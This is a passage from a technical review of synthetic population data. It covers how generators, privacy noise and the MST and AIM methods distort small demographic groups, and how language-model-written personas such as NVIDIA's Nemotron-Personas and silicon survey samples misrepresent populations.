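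Decision trees also slightly overstated the link between high education and high income among Black women, which Sen and colleagues warn could hide a real disparity. The worst generators showed little difference in fidelity between groups because they represented everyone badly. One GAN, ADSGAN, generated no records of children.

### Ethnic groups in two health datasets

Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), at Brunel University London and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also scored generators by group in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*. They compared CTGAN and TVAE with three others. CopulaGAN combines a GAN with a copula, DECAF is a GAN that builds each attribute from its presumed causes, and BayesBoost is a Bayesian network that generates extra people from groups that are rare or hard to predict. Each method generated 150 files from each of two datasets, one of 10,000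 heart attack records that were themselves synthetic and one of 1,879 diabetes records.

In the paper's example files, some generators left out entire ethnic groups. DECAF produced nobody in the "other" or "unknown" categories of the heart data or the "other" category of the diabetes data. TVAE produced no patients of mixed ethnicity in the heart data and no Asian patients in the diabetes data. It apparently also left out white patients, the largest group in the heart data, while producing too many patients of "unknown" ethnicity. CTGAN and CopulaGAN kept the proportions roughly right, and BayesBoost nearly doubled the size of some minority groups.

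The way the team prepared the data may explain some of this. They coded ethnicity as a number, with 4 for "unknown" and 5 for "white", and scaled it like a measurement, so a generated value just below 5 could have turned a white patient into one of unknown ethnicity.

Alattal and colleagues then trained classifiers on each file and tested them on original records they had set aside. The table gives results for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The ratios compare each group with Asian patients, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. For the heart data, the ratios compare how often the classifier predicts a heart attack in patients with the same actual outcome. For the diabetes data, they compare the share of positive predictions that are correct.

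| Training data | Heart: accuracy | Heart: Black patients | Heart: "other" patients | Diabetes: accuracy | Diabetes: white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.914 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.906 | 1.00 |
| BayesBoost | 0.919 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.882 | 1.02 |
| TVAE | 0.904 | 1.57 | 0.73 | 0.840 | 1.16 |
| CTGAN | 0.889 | 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.545 | 9.49 |
| CopulaGAN | 0.887 | 1.44 | 0.37 | 0.542 | 10.27 |
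| DECAF | 0.799 | 1.89 | 0.64 | 0.601 | 0.13 |

CTGAN produced about the right number of patients in the "other" category, but the ratio for them fell from 0.98 to 0.37, which suggests that it got the relation between their traits and their illness wrong. TVAE preserved the first kind of ratio best overall, even though it left out whole groups. It could do so because a classifier trained without Asian patients applies to them the patterns it learned from everyone else, which works if the illness follows the same pattern in both groups. A good fairness score for a classifier is therefore no evidence that its training data represents a group.

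The most extreme ratios mean little, because the classifiers trained on the two GANs' diabetes data were hardly better than guessing. The diabetes test set also had only about 376 patients across all ethnicities. The deep models ran on their default settings, so the study compares how they perform without tuning.

### Generating extra minority records

The most common remedy is to generate extra records for the small group until it is as large as the others. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) cites a series of papers that propose this for health data, including work by Ktena and colleagues that found it made the classification of medical images fairer. In the Brunel study, BayesBoost appears to help on the heart data, where it raised the F1 score of a random forest from 0.588 with the original records to 0.619, and that of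 a logistic regression from 0.585 to 0.642. On the diabetes data, it made all three types of classifier worse. Alattal and colleagues didn't test whether giving the rare records more weight would have done as well.

Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, argue that it usually would. Their "minority" is the group with the rarer outcome, such as patients with a complication, rather than a demographic group. They judge how valid a synthetic minority record is by how likely a real person with the same attributes would be to belong to the minority.

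Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test is positive for 30 of the ill and 95 of the healthy. A perfect generator of ill patients would give 60% of them a positive test. But among real patients, only 24% of those who test positive and 2% of those who test negative are ill. Real patients with the same mix of test results as the synthetic ones would therefore have an average chance of illness of 15%, so the invalidity is 85%. No generator can avoid this without misrepresenting the ill. If the test separated the ill from the healthy perfectly, the synthetic patients would all be valid, but a classifier would work without them.

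Their case for redundancy is a short calculation. Let $\pi_1$ be the minority's share of the data, $f_1(x)$ its true distribution, $g(x)$ the generator's distribution and $w$ the amount of synthetic data added. The extra records change the log-odds that a well-calibrated classifier gives to attributes $x$ by

$$\log\left(1+\frac{w}{\pi_1}\,\frac{g(x)}{f_1(x)}\right)$$

If the generator is perfect, $g=f_1$ and the log-odds change by the same amount for everyone. Doubling the number of ill patients adds $\log 2$, so a patient with a true risk of 20% gets a prediction of 33%. The patients' ranking stays the same, so lowering the threshold for a positive prediction would have the same effect without distorting the risks. If the generator is imperfect, it adds errors that no change of threshold can remove.

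Hassanat and colleagues tested 91 methods, nearly all of which create records from nearby real ones. They compared each with three simple alternatives: leaving the data alone, weighting the rarer class, or adjusting the threshold. Across six datasets and three types of classifier, the best method never had a statistically significant advantage in F1 over the best alternative. Many methods raised F1 compared with no adjustment, by a median of 0.06, but the median change in how well the classifier ranked people was almost exactly zero. CTGAN, TVAE and a diffusion model did no better.

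The redundancy argument is convincing for classifiers, but calling the other synthetic records "invalid" is misleading, because 18% to 84% of real minority records fail the same test. For someone building a synthetic population, this isn't a fault, since many ill people do resemble healthy ones. Hassanat and colleagues make an exception for generators that use information from outside the sample, such as other data or a model of how a disease works.

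### Extra records for ethnic groups

Balancing demographic groups is different because it can change how well a shared classifier fits each group. Suppose patients with a symptom have a 30% risk of disease in the majority group and a 50% risk in a minority group that makes up 10% of patients. If the symptom is equally common in both groups and the classifier doesn't use group membership, it learns a risk of 32% for patients with the symptom. If the data is balanced so that the groups are the same size, it learns 40%. Its error falls from 18 to 10 percentage points for the minority and rises from 2 to 10 for the majority.

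Simulations by Kumar and Rose support this reasoning. When attributes predicted the outcome the same way in both groups, extra records only added noise. When they predicted it differently, results for an underrepresented group improved with weighting, repeating real records, or SMOTE, which interpolates between real records. CTGAN helped much less than these methods.

They then tried the same four methods on real heart-failure patients. They trained classifiers to predict who would die in hospital, using 43,663 hospital stays from a Boston medical centre or 23,566 from Stanford, and tested them on 37,008 later stays at Stanford. No method consistently improved the ranking of patients within ethnic groups, and some made it worse.

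This is so hard because the smallest groups contain few real patients. The earlier Stanford data has 13,098 stays by white patients and 79 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, two of whom (3%) died. Balancing the groups requires about 166 synthetic records for every real one, so more than 300 synthetic deaths would be based on those two.

Recall, the share of deaths that the classifier predicts, did sometimes improve. CTGAN raised it by 4 to 13 points for some groups when the classifiers predicted death at a risk of 50% or more, but not at thresholds chosen for accuracy. Weighting and repeating records raised recall and precision by up to 15 points for some groups in one type of classifier, even at thresholds chosen for accuracy. Kumar and Rose recommend considering these two methods as simpler alternatives to synthetic records.

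Extra minority records are therefore most likely to help when groups differ in how their traits predict the outcome, the classifier has to treat the groups alike, and the sample contains enough real members to show the difference. Even then, weighting the real minority records can often achieve the same result. Generated records have a clearer advantage if they add information from outside the sample, or if the purpose is to test software on rare kinds of people. In a file meant to represent a population, extra records make the group too large unless analysts weight it down.

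### Noise that ignores the size of the group

Privacy protection adds another error, and it is worst for small groups. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what an agency releases. Suppose two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one person's record, and let $P_D(A)$ be the probability that the agency's method, applied to $D$, gives a result in the set $A$. The method must satisfy

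$$P_D(A)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_{D'}(A)$$

for every such set $A$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11.

To release a count, an agency can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2/\varepsilon$, which is about 14 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Adding or removing a person changes any count by at most one, so the noise is the same size for every cell. A noisy count can also be negative, and a common fix is to replace negative counts with zero. This biases small cells upwards:

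| Real count | Noise as a share of the count | Average count after removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.0 |
| 2 | 707% | 6.1 |
| 20 | 71% | 20.7 |
| 20,000 | 0.07% | 20,000 |

In the earlier example of a synthetic town of 1,000 people with at least 13,400 empty cells, this procedure would add about 67,000 people who don't exist. After scaling back to 1,000, almost everyone in the town would be a product of the noise. Adding noise to the full table therefore doesn't work, which is why many private generators use low-order marginals instead.

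### How MST and AIM choose tables

*Winning the NIST Contest* (2021) describes the general method, which is to select tables, measure them with noise, and generate records from a model fitted to the results. Its own version, MST, is named after the maximum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the attributes through the strongest associations. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that MST uses part of its privacy budget to find this tree, which then determines which tables it measures. With ten attributes, the tree includes 9 of the 45 possible pairs. The program Private-PGM then finds a joint distribution that best fits the noisy tables.

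AIM, which McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of the same name, chooses its tables one at a time:

1. It measures all the single-attribute tables with a small part of the budget, as *PRISMA* (2026) describes, and fits a first model.
2. It compares the model with the real data on every candidate table and picks one where the error is large. The choice is partly random, because always choosing the worst table could leak private information.
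3. It adds noise to that table, and Private-PGM refits the model to everything measured so far.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out, then draws synthetic people from the model.

Under *PRISMA*'s accounting rule, measuring a table with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ uses $1/(2\sigma^2)$ of the privacy budget, so halving the noise uses four times as much. *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models* (2024) notes that AIM may measure only a small fraction of the candidate tables before it stops.

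This selection also puts small groups at a disadvantage. *FLAIM* (2023) describes AIM as choosing the table that the current data approximates worst. If AIM adds up the errors in all the cells, putting every member of a 20-person group in the wrong cell adds at most 40 to a table's error, while putting 1% of a 20,000-person majority in the wrong cell adds 400. AIM provides limits on the error of each table, including those it never measured, but a limit of 100 people for a whole table doesn't rule out misplacing all 20 members of a small group.

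MST's tree also cannot represent a relation that differs between groups. If race and income are both linked only to education, income depends on education in the same way for everyone. Sen and colleagues found that MST, like the decision trees, strengthened the link between high education and high income for Black women, as one would expect if the model applied the majority's pattern to them.

### Who loses under privacy protection

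Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested three private generators on census, hospital, shopping and image data. They found that privacy can either even out group sizes or make small groups smaller, depending on the generator. PrivBayes, a Bayesian network built from noisy tables, made group sizes more equal as privacy increased, which the researchers attribute to replacing negative counts with zero. PATE-GAN made small groups smaller. It trains several "teacher" discriminators on separate parts of the data and passes on their noisy votes, so with ten teachers, each would see about two members of a 20-person group. DP-WGAN had mixed effects.

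At nearly every privacy level, PATE-GAN produced almost no women from the census data when they made up less than 10% of the records. Some of this is ordinary mode collapse, since even without any privacy protection it failed to produce a rare digit in the image data.

Small groups suffered other errors even when the synthetic data included the right number of their members or too many. Classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy for the smaller group whether the generator had shrunk or enlarged it. With strong privacy, PATE-GAN also created an association between sex and the outcome, although Ganev and colleagues had balanced the original data so that there was none.

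Smaller groups were harmed even under weaker privacy protection. Ganev and colleagues showed this most clearly with private classifiers trained directly on the census records. When women made up half the data, accuracy fell more for women than for men only at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 or less, where a larger $\varepsilon$ means weaker privacy. This threshold rose to 1 when women made up 10% of the data and to 10 when they made up 5%. When they made up 1%, accuracy fell more for women even at an $\varepsilon$ of 100.

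The NIST archive makes it possible to compare MST and AIM on the same ten attributes and the same score as before:

| Generator | $\varepsilon$ | Overall score | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 1 | 898 | 108 |
| MST | 5 | 907 | 95 |
| MST | 10 | 906 | 101 |
| AIM | 1 | 938 | 77 |
| AIM | 5 | 960 | 48 |
| AIM | 10 | 964 | 46 |

Weaker privacy reduced AIM's gap but hardly changed MST's, so most of MST's inequality probably comes from its tree rather than noise. Both are also less equal than random samples with similar overall scores, and AIM at $\varepsilon=10$ has twice the gap of the random 40% sample. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 gives only weak privacy protection. In another test by Sen and colleagues, a simple noisy table with that setting reproduced every unique person in the original data.

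Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested whether standard fairness corrections can undo the damage. They trained classifiers on private synthetic versions of four datasets, mostly made with AIM, at twelve privacy levels from 0.05 to 20. The corrections change the training data, the training process or the finished classifier's decisions.

On average, the corrections narrowed the gap between groups by 12 points for the share of actual positives found and by 9 points for the share of positive predictions. Each of these gaps narrowed in about three quarters of nearly 21,000 comparisons. But the gap in accuracy grew by 2 points. Adjusting decisions after they were made usually gave the best balance between fairness and accuracy, even when Angelozzi and Arcolezi used only private data to do it.

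These corrections change a classifier's decisions but not the synthetic people, so they don't help a planner or researcher who wants to study the group itself. Even the corrected classifiers were much less accurate when trained on MST's synthetic data than on real data, no matter how weak the privacy protection was. An agency that wants to preserve how attributes relate within a minority group would do better to use AIM and include among its candidate tables some that combine group membership with those attributes.

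## Personas written by language models

A persona is a description of an invented person, ranging from a short list of attributes to a full life story. Researchers can ask a language model to invent the whole person, or they can draw attributes such as age and occupation from a statistical model and have the language model write only the text. Both methods produce convincing individuals, but when the language model chooses the attributes, their proportions across the population are badly wrong.

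### People invented from personality scores

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) tested what language models fill in when a prompt specifies only someone's personality. They gave five models 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test. For each set, the model had to invent a matching person and state their age, gender, race, religion, politics, sexual orientation, occupation and home. The answers came from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o imitated a group of young people, 79% of them women, with an average age of about 19.

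The invented people averaged 28 to 32 years old and lived mostly in large US cities such as Chicago and New York. The table gives some of their other attributes, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Women | White | Agnostic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 85% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 23% | 33% |
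| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 37% | 43% |

No model produced any Muslims or Jews. The study has no target population, so it can't measure the error in each share, but because the rows differ, no population could match more than one of them. The shares hardly changed from run to run, so generating more personas would not add the missing people.

The models reproduced what the prompt specified. When GPT-4o's personas retook the test, they averaged 2.16 out of 6 for extraversion, compared with 2.26 in the original answers. But changing the personas' personality also changed their demographics in ways that suggest stereotypes. When Amidei and colleagues altered the answers to give every persona the highest score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, the share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.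 Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to non-binary identity.

All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's synthetic data software, mentions a later test in which a language model used alone failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages.

### Adding detail to real demographics

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with correct demographics by drawing 1,000 people per US state from census data on the joint distribution of attributes such as age, sex and race. The simplest personas had only these attributes. In the second version, a language model added income, education and occupation, choosing from census categories. The third also had subjective attributes such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, and the fourth was a free-form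 description. Using six models, they produced about a million personas.

Language models then voted as these people in simulated presidential elections. With Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and voter, the plain census personas came closest to the real 2024 result. The vote moved left as model-written content increased, until the Democrats won every state. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, and when one model voted as personas written by another.

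All four versions start from the same census attributes, so weighting the personas by age, sex, race and state could not remove the drift. The error is in what the model adds to each person. Li and colleagues found that the descriptions became more positive in tone as they grew more detailed. When asked about everyday choices, personas with more model-written content were more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap ordinary one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers for comparison, so these results show only that the added text changes the personas' answers.

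More detail in a persona may not always do harm. According to *MetaPersona* (2026), an earlier method called Anthology showed that rich life stories work better than plain demographic lists. Anthology has a language model write varied first-person stories, then selects those that match a survey's respondents. This selection may partly explain why its results differ from those of Li and colleagues, who did not select among the personas the model wrote.

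### How NVIDIA builds its personas

Nemotron-Personas is a collection of persona datasets from the chip company NVIDIA, which uses them to train its own language models. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes four steps:

1. The program draws a score for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. It replaces each score with one of five labels and a stock description. An extraversion score of 41, for example, becomes "low" and "Generally reserved".
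2. A probabilistic graphical model, the family of models that includes Bayesian networks, draws the person's age, sex, education, marital status, occupation and location. NVIDIA fits it to census tables, administrative records and public surveys.
3. A language model receives this profile and writes the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies.
4. A second request to a language model turns everything into nine descriptions, which present the person as a worker, a patient, a traveller, a cook and so on.

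The language model therefore doesn't determine how many old people or farmers there are. It still writes the hobbies, ambitions and attitudes, so the drift that Li and colleagues found could return there. The account also contains no mention of a link between the personality scores and age or sex, although Amidei and colleagues cite research in which women score higher on neuroticism.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas collection has about 53 million personas for seven countries, but NVIDIA counts each description of a person as a separate persona. The Korean set has one million people with seven descriptions each, so it counts as 7 million personas, according to Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics*. Its population figures come from releases of Korea's national statistics service dated 2020 to 2026. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended*, the documentation for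 a larger version, also lists Supreme Court data on names, data on health check-ups, and a survey of eating habits. The US set uses figures from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics and covers more than 560 occupations, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025).

Official tables don't combine all of a persona's attributes, so NVIDIA fills the gaps with independence assumptions, which it documents. In *Nemotron-Personas-USA-Extended* (2025), for example, occupation doesn't depend on postal area once education, age and sex are known. A man in a port would therefore be as likely to be a fisherman as a man of the same age and education in a desert town. In *Nemotron-Personas-Japan-Extended*, occupation doesn't depend on education once prefecture and sex are known, so a woman who left school early would be as likely to be a doctor as a female graduate in the same prefecture.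 In the Korean set, sex, income, education and field of study each affect occupation separately, with no interaction between them.

### Weak associations in the Korean set

In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) checked the Korean personas against official data. Taken one at a time, the attributes that matter most to survey researchers matched well. The share of each sex was off by 0.06 percentage points, and the share of each province was off by the same amount on average.

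Bae then compared associations using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). A ratio below 0.7 counts as a failure. The references for names and military service are approximations based on official rates.

| Attributes | V in personas | V in reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |
| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
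| Sex, age and labour-force participation | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |

Women make up 29% of machine operators among the personas, compared with 10% in the official figures, and 40% of managers, compared with 19%. Only 40% of the personas with education degrees have professional jobs, compared with 83% in a survey of recent graduates. Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Among the personas, only 1.1% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, and the share is higher for men in their early thirties.

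A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee a good match, because V measures only how strong an association is. Labour-force participation has a ratio near 1, yet the rate for people aged 60 and over is about 13 percentage points too low.

Some of these results depend on Bae's choices. The personas' jobs are free text, and Bae used rules to sort 2,120 job titles into nine groups. With a partly hand-checked sorting, the ratio for sex and occupation rises to between 0.71 and 0.73, which just passes, though more than a quarter of the association is still missing. The graduate survey covers people 18 to 20 months after they finish university, while the personas are aged 19 to 99. But restricting the comparison to personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees did not reduce the main gap.

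Bae links the occupation errors to NVIDIA's independence assumption, which may well contribute. For example, if the generator averaged separate predictions from sex and field of study, both associations with occupation would be weaker. But a model without combined effects can still match the table of sex by occupation exactly, as iterative proportional fitting can match several published tables at once. The US set also points to another cause, because its documentation allows occupation to depend on sex, yet Bae's figures imply that women make up about half of its construction labourers, compared with 4% in reality. Bae suggests that the flattening could come from a deliberate choice by NVIDIA, from the language model or from the software's default settings, and only NVIDIA has the details needed to determine which.

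Personas that aren't based on a statistical model may be worse. Bae applied the same test to PersonaHub, a large collection of personas derived from web text, and found a ratio of 0.35 for sex and occupation. But this is weak evidence, because only 1,591 of the million personas examined had a clear sex and one of the four occupations tested.

### The same file against different official figures

Bae found that unmarried people were underrepresented in the Korean set by 9.3 points compared with one official table, but by only 2 to 3 points compared with another. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, systematically studied how such gaps depend on the reference figures. They divided the million personas into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, and measured the total variation distance from several sets of official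 figures. They also adjusted the personas to each set by raking (iterative proportional fitting).

| Reference | Distance | Distance after raking |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' register, April 2026 | 0.0181 | 0.0073 |
| Residents' register, January 2025 | 0.0075 | 0.0068 |
| Residents' register, October 2024 | 0.0083 | 0.0070 |
| Census, Korean nationals, November 2024 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 |

A distance of 0.0181 means that the share of any group made up of these cells is wrong by at most 1.81 percentage points. The personas never changed, but their distance from the register ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0222 over 19 months of figures because the population changed. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the register moved by 0.0160, more than twice the personas' distance from the earlier figures. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2% of the personas, which matches January 2025, but by April 2026 the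 real share was 16.3%. A researcher who looked only at the latest figures might mistake this change in the population for the generator's failure to produce enough old people.

The definition of the population matters about as much. The register includes Koreans living abroad and leaves out foreign residents. The census counts people who live in the country, and including the 1.9 million adult foreigners raises the distance for 2024 from 0.0056 to 0.0142.

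Song and Hong also calculated that a million people drawn at random from the official distribution would differ from it by a distance of about 0.0051 by chance, and that treating sex, age group and province as independent would give a distance of 0.0520. The personas are therefore almost as close to the Korean nationals of late 2024 on these three attributes as a random draw would be. This doesn't prove that NVIDIA used that census, because Song and Hong could test only a few candidates.

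Raking leaves some error because it corrects the marginals and not the individual cells. If the official count for every cell is available, each persona can instead get a weight equal to its cell's official share divided by that cell's share of the personas. The distance is then zero by construction. This worked because even the smallest of the 204 cells contained 246 personas. With single years of age, there are 2,754 cells, and weighting cannot correct the 25 that contain no personas.

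Neither adjustment corrects the errors in education, occupation or the written descriptions. The cell weights for April 2026 range from 0.87 to 1.24. Even if every female machine operator had the lowest weight and every male operator the highest, women's share of machine operators would fall only from 29% to about 23%, still more than twice the official figure.

### Selecting personas that match people

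Another approach is to generate far more personas than necessary, then keep a set that resembles the population. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, began with posts by real people on Reddit, Twitter and blogs. A language model wrote a persona summarising each author who had at least six suitable posts. Another model scored these summaries, and filtering by score removed about 30% of them, leaving more than 160,000 personas.

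A language model then took a Big Five personality test as each persona. The reference was the answers of a million people from 223 countries and regions. Let $x_i$ be the answers of persona $i$, and let $\hat r_{\text{human}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{persona}}$ be the estimated densities of human and persona answers. Each persona gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\hat r_{\text{human}}(x_i)}{\hat r_{\text{persona}}(x_i)}$$

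which is high for kinds of people that the pool has too few of. The method keeps the 70% of personas with the highest weights.

The second stage uses optimal transport to pair the remaining personas with the human respondents so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch of a pair is the weighted sum of squared differences between their answers. If $\bar c_i$ is the average mismatch for persona $i$, the program draws the final 5,000 personas with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\bar c_i/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ favors close matches more strongly.

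Suppose half of all people are introverts, but only 20 of 100 personas are. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for introverts and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for extraverts. Drawing personas in proportion to these weights would give equal numbers of introverts and extraverts. Keeping the 70 personas with the highest weights instead leaves 20 introverts and 50 extraverts, so only 29% are introverts. In the second stage, 30% of the extraverted personas' pairings must be with introverted humans, which raises these personas' cost and makes the program draw them less often. Whether introverts end up at 50% depends on $\tau$. Neither stage could add introverts if the pool had none.

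In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) matched personas to survey respondents by demographics. They had a language model write first-person life stories for about 3,000 users of the social network Bluesky, based on each user's posts. Another model read each story and repeatedly answered questions about the person's demographics, which gave a probability for each category. A greedy algorithm then assigned each respondent in a real survey the persona with the closest demographic profile.

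When a language model infers the demographics of personas, matching those personas to a population relies on the model's guesses, which may be wrong. *Anamnesis* (2026), which describes a collection of 34,907 life stories, notes that a language model inferred their demographics.

### Whether the match carries over to other traits

Let $x$ be the attributes used for selection and $y$ some other trait. Write $p$ for the population and $q$ for the pool of personas. Even if selection matches $x$ perfectly, and personas with the same $x$ are equally likely to be chosen, the share of people with trait $y$ is still wrong by

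$$\sum_x p(x)\big(q(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x)\big)$$

If the introverts in a pool of personas read far more than real introverts do, having the right number of introverts won't give the right number of readers. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias.

Hu and colleagues tested their selected personas on three personality scales they had not used for selection, including one for grit. The table gives the average of four distances from human answers, and the average error in the correlations between traits across all four tests. Lower values are better.

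| Personas | Big Five | Three other scales | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written freely by GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.441 | 1.07 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.417 | 0.441 | 0.87 |
| Random 5,000 from the pool | 0.263 | 0.239 | 0.38 |
| Selected 5,000 | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.37 |

Selection reduced the error by 29% on the Big Five, but by only 5% on the other scales and 4% in the correlations. Hu and colleagues emphasise that their personas did 33% better on the other scales than the best existing set, but the random 5,000 already had about nine tenths of that advantage. Basing personas on what real people wrote helped much more than selecting among those personas. By contrast, Nemotron's use of census demographics gave it no clear advantage over GPT-4o's invented people in the distribution of personality scores.

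The team also adapted the selected personas to particular groups by retrieving similar ones and having a language model rewrite them. Compared with the original pool, this reduced the error by 67% on a survey of US teenagers' health and risk behaviour, but by only 5% to 11% on surveys of values in East Asia, North America and Western Europe. Much of the gain on the teenage survey probably comes simply from rewriting adult personas as teenagers.

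Demographic matching in Synthia left large errors too. On two surveys of Americans, from 2018 and 2021, the average distance between the personas' answers and the real ones was 0.35 and 0.38, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for a human baseline. Anthology's invented life stories had distances of 0.35 and 0.43. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute Synthia's advantage largely to consistency, since 18% of its stories contain contradictions, compared with 63% of Anthology's. But consistency can't be the main requirement, because an older set of personas written by people had contradictions in only 4% of them, yet its distance in a preliminary test on the 2021 survey was 0.58, compared with Synthia's 0.34.

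## Language models answering as members of a population

In a silicon sample, a language model answers a survey as each person in a synthetic population. Researchers call a simulated respondent a digital twin if it copies a particular real person, usually from that person's earlier answers. Let $x$ be a person's attributes and $y$ their answer to a question. Then the joint distribution is $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. The synthetic population determines $p(x)$, which researchers can copy from a census or survey. The language model determines $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of answers among people with attributes $x$, and most of the errors arise here.

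### From a profile to a set of answers

Making a silicon sample takes four steps:

1. The researcher writes a profile for each respondent, often with the age, sex, education and party of a real survey participant.
2. A prompt combines the profile with a survey question. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) compared a casual prompt, which addresses the model as the respondent, with a formal one that lists the same attributes as fields in a survey record.
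3. The researcher reads the answer from the model's token probabilities or has the model write one.
4. The researcher adds up the answers for each group or for the whole population.

Suppose a model is about to answer a question about happiness. It gives "very happy" a probability of 18%, "quite happy" 63%, "not very happy" 8.1% and "not at all happy" 0.9%, and the other 10% goes to words that aren't valid answers. Dividing each probability by 90% gives a distribution of 20%, 70%, 9% and 1%. This method needs only one request per profile, but some commercial models don't provide the probabilities, so researchers have to sample written answers instead.

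Some studies keep only the most common of several answers, or set the temperature to zero so that the model always gives its most likely answer. Both choices can reduce variety, as a low temperature does when a language model generates records.

### The case for silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) made the case for silicon samples in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 profiles of participants in the American National Election Studies and had it answer as those people. Its votes for president in 2012, 2016 and 2020 had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the votes the participants reported. But the profiles included party and ideology, which predict most Americans' votes, so a simple rule based on those two would also have done well.

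Park and colleagues (2024) used much richer profiles in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as each person. The model gave the person's answer about 69% of the time. People repeated their own answers two weeks later about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

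A model can agree with most individuals and still get the population's distribution of answers wrong. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question, and nothing in their profiles distinguishes them from those who answer no. A model that always answers yes agrees with 60% of people, while one that answers yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the distribution but agrees with only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of people on average.

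Silicon samples can also predict the results of survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups see different versions of a question or message. Huang and Lee cite a study in which such predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of thousands of lay people. Accuracy here is judged on the average difference in responses between versions, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. If true support is 50% with one message and 55% with another, a model that predicts 70% and 75% gets the 5-point effect exactly right.

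Market research provides another favourable result. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Aslak and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 respondents. The researchers, from the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash describe in words how likely a consumer was to buy each product. A program then compared each description with a reference sentence for every point on a five-point scale and turned the similarities into a distribution of ratings.

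This method reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability. The score is the correlation between the products' average synthetic and human ratings, divided by the correlation that two groups of people would have. It is a good measure for a company that wants to know which product people will prefer. But it could be high even if every average were too high, or if the model mixed up the preferences of rich and poor customers.

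### Erased, exaggerated and misplaced differences

Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, propose a way to measure whether a model reproduces the differences between groups. They divide the population into $n$ cells by attributes such as age and education. For a question with $K$ ordered answers, $s_i$ is the distribution of real answers in cell $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's distribution. For any two distributions $p$ and $q$, let $F_k$ and $G_k$ be the shares of people who choose one of the first $k$ answers. The distance between the distributions is the average gap between these shares:

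$$d(p,q)=\frac{|F_1-G_1|+\cdots+|F_{K-1}-G_{K-1}|}{K-1}$$

This is the Wasserstein distance scaled to run from 0 to 1, so confusing "very happy" with "quite happy" counts for less than confusing it with "not at all happy". Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the real and simulated answers:

$$S_{\text{acc}}=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d(s_i,m_i)$$

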